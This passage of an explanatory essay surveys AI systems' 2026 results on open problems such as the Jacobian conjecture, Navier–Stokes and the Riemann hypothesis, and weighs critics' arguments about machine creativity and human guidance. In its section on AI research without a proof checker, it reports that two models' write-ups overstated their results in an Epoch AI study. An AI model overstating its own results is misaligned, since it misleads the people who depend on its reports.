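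He also admitted that scaling had surprised him. He had thought that a system would need a deep grasp of abstract concepts before it could master language, but language turned out to be easier than that. He compared the text on the internet to oil that people happened to find just as they learned how to use it. Zewe (2026), in *What does it mean to be a scientist*, quotes him as saying that AI "became a commercial technology a bit quicker than we anticipated". He underestimated scaling once and could do so again with originality. But the internet contains far more examples of good prose than of people changing the basic assumptions of a science, so there may not be enough data for scaling to work as well there.

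The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that demands like this one move the goalposts. His *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026) describes a fellow researcher who, less than a week after news of the proof, said that AI was incapable of genuine creativity because it had never come up with a question of that importance. The complaint is fair against anyone who would earlier have accepted such a proof as sufficient, but not against Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that he had always treated inventing hypotheses as a benchmark, and asked whether a system that plays Go could have invented the game. His standard is very high, since hardly anyone has posed a question as fruitful as Riemann's, and a system that failed to meet that standard could still do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.

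## How AI has done on unsolved problems and original research

In 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. How much each result counts against the critics depends on who chose the problem, who supplied the strategy and how people know the answer is right.

### Two false conjectures

In May, AI disproved the Erdős conjecture that Mullainathan discussed, partly with ideas already in the literature. The same month, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Nexus system had solved nine of Erdős's problems on its own, according to a timeline from Lean, the most popular proof checker.

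In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. The conjecture concerns functions made of polynomials, such as

f(x, y) = (x + y², y)

The Jacobian determinant of a function measures how much it stretches areas or volumes near each point. For this f it is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial function, which takes (u, v) to (u − v², v), undoes f. The conjecture was that whenever a polynomial function's determinant is a nonzero constant, some polynomial function undoes the original. Alpöge's counterexample has three variables, according to *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026). Anyone can check such a counterexample with algebra alone, by calculating the determinant and then showing that nothing undoes the function,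 for example by finding two points that it sends to the same place.

Akhil Mathew, a mathematician in Chicago, had suggested the problem to Alpöge. He told Fortune (2026) that people could check the answer, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. A simpler equation shows how that can happen. If x starts at 1 and grows at a rate of x², then x = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 100 at t = 0.99 and has no value at t = 1. In a real fluid, internal friction smooths out differences in speed, but nobody knew whether it always prevents a blow-up.

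OpenAI proved in September that the Navier–Stokes equations do not always have smooth solutions. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that 10,000 agents found the proof, using an unreleased model and directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The problem was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's timetable. On 1 September the company heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the seven, so it set its agents to work on all the open ones. They solved Navier–Stokes in about 88 hours, writing 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

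Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate the 166-page paper, assuming 40 hours for a textbook page and 20 times as long for a research page. The comparison with those 17 hours is rough, because many agents may have been working in parallel.

The rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had spent almost a year on related problems with a lot of help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Their strategy came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) explains that they build a flow by repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples. The slower motion already in the flow amplifies the ripples until they dominate, and then they add the next round. This gave them a blow-up for several fluid equations when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

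Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that the two teams' proofs differ significantly. But it said it could not rule out that data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products had helped improve its models. The agents had at least one advantage that earlier mathematicians lacked, a rumour that somebody had succeeded. Nobody outside OpenAI can establish whether they also benefited from the drafts.

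Lean's check establishes that the theorem is true, but it doesn't cover the accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. A reader who wants to know why fluids blow up therefore can't assume that the written argument is sound just because the Lean proof is.

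### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it in simple terms. If each whole number x above 1 had an independent chance of 1/ln x of being prime, we could add up these chances to get the expected number of primes up to n. The hypothesis is that the actual number differs from this by no more than roughly √n. Up to a million, the expected number is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498. The difference is about 129, which is within √n, or 1,000.

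Number theorists usually work with an equivalent conjecture that, apart from a well-understood family of inputs, the Riemann zeta function equals zero only on a single line, called the critical line.

In August Anthropic asked Claude to work directly on the hypothesis. According to TechSpot, Claude used 60 copies of itself to explore approaches and check the work, and tried 650 ideas that failed. It then turned to the question of how many of the zeros must lie on the line, and improved the known minimum. People contributed mostly encouragement, such as telling the model to "keep going". Anthropic says two of its mathematicians examined the result and another employee worked with Claude to translate it into Lean. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from approaches like these to the hypothesis itself.

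On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to open problems. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts, while Torres cites a count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. One result showed that no nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function is more than 3/8 away from the critical line. This limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to n to roughly n^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly n^(1/2). For n = 10¹⁶, these bounds are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

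Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. He chose the problem himself, having dreamed of solving it since childhood. The strategy comes from Sergei Stepanov's method for a related problem, limiting how many solutions an equation has. Suppose a polynomial of degree 1,000 is zero at every solution. A polynomial has no more zeros than its degree, so there are at most 1,000 solutions. If the polynomial is zero ten times over at each solution, as (x − 3)¹⁰ is at x = 3, there are at most 100. Mathematicians detect these repeated zeros by differentiating, and nobody had a good substitute for differentiation when working with whole numbers.

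Alpöge writes that he was combining two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified case, and that he steered the work towards the right setting for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude proposed imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and suggested that a sum over the primes up to X needs a chain of about √X lifts. Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later steps. He also credits OpenAI's October release, in which he recognised Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. The work took about six weeks.

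The written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the Lean code, 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two programs confirmed that the theorem it proves exactly matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported adding that statement to the library, so it was not written to suit the proof. Several independent proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

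This degree of certainty is unusual, as a human attempt that appeared on the same day shows. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months, but within about eight hours people using AI models reported problems in it.

### Optimisation and complexity

Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts considers the two big open problems in optimisation. Both concern linear programming, which means finding the best choice under limits that are simple sums. For example, a bakery might want the most profitable mix of bread and cake it can make with a fixed supply of flour and oven time. The permitted choices form a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape with one dimension for each quantity to choose. If there is a best choice, one can usually be found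 at a corner.

OpenAI's AI found an efficient method for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. It also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a polyhedron. The conjecture grew out of a question that Warren Hirsch asked in 1957. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that the proof passed verification in Lean.

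The two answers are compatible. The standard simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges. If even the shortest path between some corners is very long, no rule for choosing the next edge can make that method fast from every starting point. An algorithm that is always fast must therefore do something other than follow edges.

The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released Lean-checked proofs that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in 1979. The related conjecture that P ≠ NP is still open. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's paper, whether its formal statements match the informal ones "was judged only by AI readers." Lean can't check whether they match, which is why Mathlib's existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis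 was so useful.

### Elliptic curves and a technique from 2006

AI played a smaller part in the search for unusual elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at (1.29, 0.383), another solution whose coordinates are fractions. Repeating this step from each new point produces infinitely many such solutions. The rank of a curve, which is 1 for this one, is the number of separate starting points needed to generate all its fractional solutions, leaving aside any that lead to only finitely many others.

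Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank for a curve from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* reports that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. People supplied the central idea, and AI helped extend it. The main question is whether ranks have an upper limit. A new record cannot answer it, because finding a curve of rank 32 does not show whether one of rank 1,000 exists.

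### Research without a proof checker

AI has done less well at inventing methods for its own field. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

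Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results are better evidence of whether models can carry out an idea than of whether they can come up with one.

The failures are a problem for Yudkowsky's view that AI will become very good at anything with a definite test. You can test a training method by training a model with it and measuring the improvement. But each trial is slow and expensive, and the result may be partly luck, whereas a proof checker quickly shows which step of a proof failed. The study covers only one invention, though, and stronger models have come out since.

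Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that the difficulty was in deciding what to try and interpreting the results rather than in the engineering.

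### A framework for quantum gravity

Physicists have looked for a quantum theory of gravity for decades. In November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and OpenAI, proposed a framework for one, which he developed with GPT-6 Astra using roughly 400 million tokens. According to VentureBeat, the 83-page preprint builds the theory from light cones, which mark the limits of what light from an event can reach, and from the regions where these cones overlap. It does not assume a fixed background of space and time.

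So far the framework has faced only theoretical tests. The preprint reports that it recovers Einstein's equations, with quantum effects as a correction, at low energies. It also reproduces the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole, which in suitable units is

S = A/4

where A is the area of the black hole's surface, along with a known small correction. Any serious candidate ought to pass these tests, and string theory also gives the entropy formula for some black holes, so passing them does not single out the right theory. The framework covers gravity in empty space, without matter. No proof checker has verified the derivations, physicists are disputing them, and no experiment supports the framework over its rivals.

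Altman asked Deutsch to imagine a model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem. Even if Chandrasekaran's framework succeeds, it would meet only the first condition, because a physicist brought the problem to the model.

Nathaniel Craig, a visiting scientist at OpenAI, also worked with Astra on how to define the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of separate points. He supplied the strategy, and Astra did most of the detailed proof, some of it in Lean. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice."

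### How much people contributed

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, finds the proof amazing but thinks current AI could not have produced it alone. He stresses Alpöge's guidance and the two million lines of formal mathematics that people had put into Mathlib. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, a brute-force success that did not carry over to much else.

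Alpöge's account supports Marcus's point about the guidance. But people gave Claude hardly any mathematical direction in August, and most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so AI can solve some hard problems without an expert's guidance. Nobody has shown that it could have proved the Riemann hypothesis that way. Cook goes further than Marcus and compares Claude's part in the Jacobian result to that of a piece of chalk. The comparison fits the Riemann proof poorly, because Claude wrote parts of it that the mathematician has yet to master.

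Marcus adds that, as far as he has heard, the proof introduces no new techniques or concepts. He wrote this two days after the announcement, when hardly anyone could have known whether it was true. The chain of theta lifts looks like a new technique, and number theorists will eventually be able to tell whether it is.

The Deep Blue comparison is weak in that Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose language model. It is stronger as a warning against inferring too much from a famous success. Some people had treated the Riemann hypothesis as a test of very advanced AI, as researchers once treated chess. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet". In November he was among the first to compile the proof, yet AI still could not do Epoch AI's office work to the standard of an employee.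 Marcus also predicted in 2024 that methods that rely on verification would help more with mathematics than with other fields. The studies by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues fit that prediction well.

### Proofs that nobody understands

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make a different complaint. They distinguish a logical proof, whose steps a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and build on. The two used to come together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without understanding why the theorem was true, but AI can now produce the first without the second. De Toffoli and Duede compare OpenAI's answer on Navier–Stokes to the 42 of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and after November they made a similar case in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

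They are right about what mathematicians want. Tao (2026) warned, five days before OpenAI's announcement, that an AI solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The answer has little direct use, for example in forecasting the weather, so much of the problem's value lay in the ideas people would develop while solving it.

It is less clear how long the Riemann proof will stay obscure. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results by how well people have digested them. A proof about frictionless fluids by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu comes first, because people can read it. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force comes second. Its broad strategy is clear, but it still needs a proper write-up. The Riemann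 proof comes last, but within five days Luke Sernau and others had cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Rubinstein's guide for human readers has reached 265 pages, though it still depends on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. Aaronson expects full understanding to take years.

The complaint proves less about creativity, because it concerns what people have gained from a proof, and a discovery can be real before anyone else understands it. If a proof had to be intelligible to people by definition, no machine could ever prove anything beyond human understanding, however good its ideas were. Blind search could not have found a proof as long as the Riemann one, so Claude must have had some way of recognising promising steps. But a Lean proof does not explain why the theorem is true, and Deutsch thinks AI cannot create that kind of knowledge. The beginning of such an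 explanation came from a person, Alpöge, who summarised the strategy he and Claude had used.

### Posing the question

Häggström's colleague objected that AI has never come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström accuses him of moving the goalposts and adds that present AI could not have met this standard. A question takes years to gain that kind of prestige, and the best models have done independent research in mathematics for less than a year.

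The history of the Riemann hypothesis supports him. Riemann wrote in 1859 that he had put aside the search for a proof after "some fleeting vain attempts", because he did not need one for his immediate purpose. A reader in the first year after publication might have taken the hypothesis for a side issue.

Lack of time does not explain everything, though. Experts can form a view of a new question without waiting decades, and those in Zhong and colleagues' study were not impressed by the AI's most unusual proposals. In mathematics, the closest recorded case of an AI choosing its own problem is Claude's switch in August from the hypothesis to the number of zeros on the line. Claude switched without being told to, but number theorists had already been working on that question for decades.

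### Predictions made in advance

Among the critics, the results count most against Marcus. Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. AI solved it a little over two years later. The results also contradict Rapaport's 2024 judgement that language models had no real ability to reason, and they are hard to reconcile with Larson's claim that machine learning cannot handle novelty.

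People who were not critics of AI were also wrong about the timing. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and a month earlier Tao had suggested 2050. Mowshowitz reports that Claude put the chance at 0.05% for a 40-day period. Häggström had said in September 2025 that he would bet on AI to solve it before a human did.

Other predictions were narrower and have not been refuted. Maynard's "no pathway" referred to the approaches Claude had used in August, and the November proof used a different one. The Riemann proof also does not refute Zahavy's claim that language models cannot make the leap to new axioms, because it starts from axioms mathematicians already accept.
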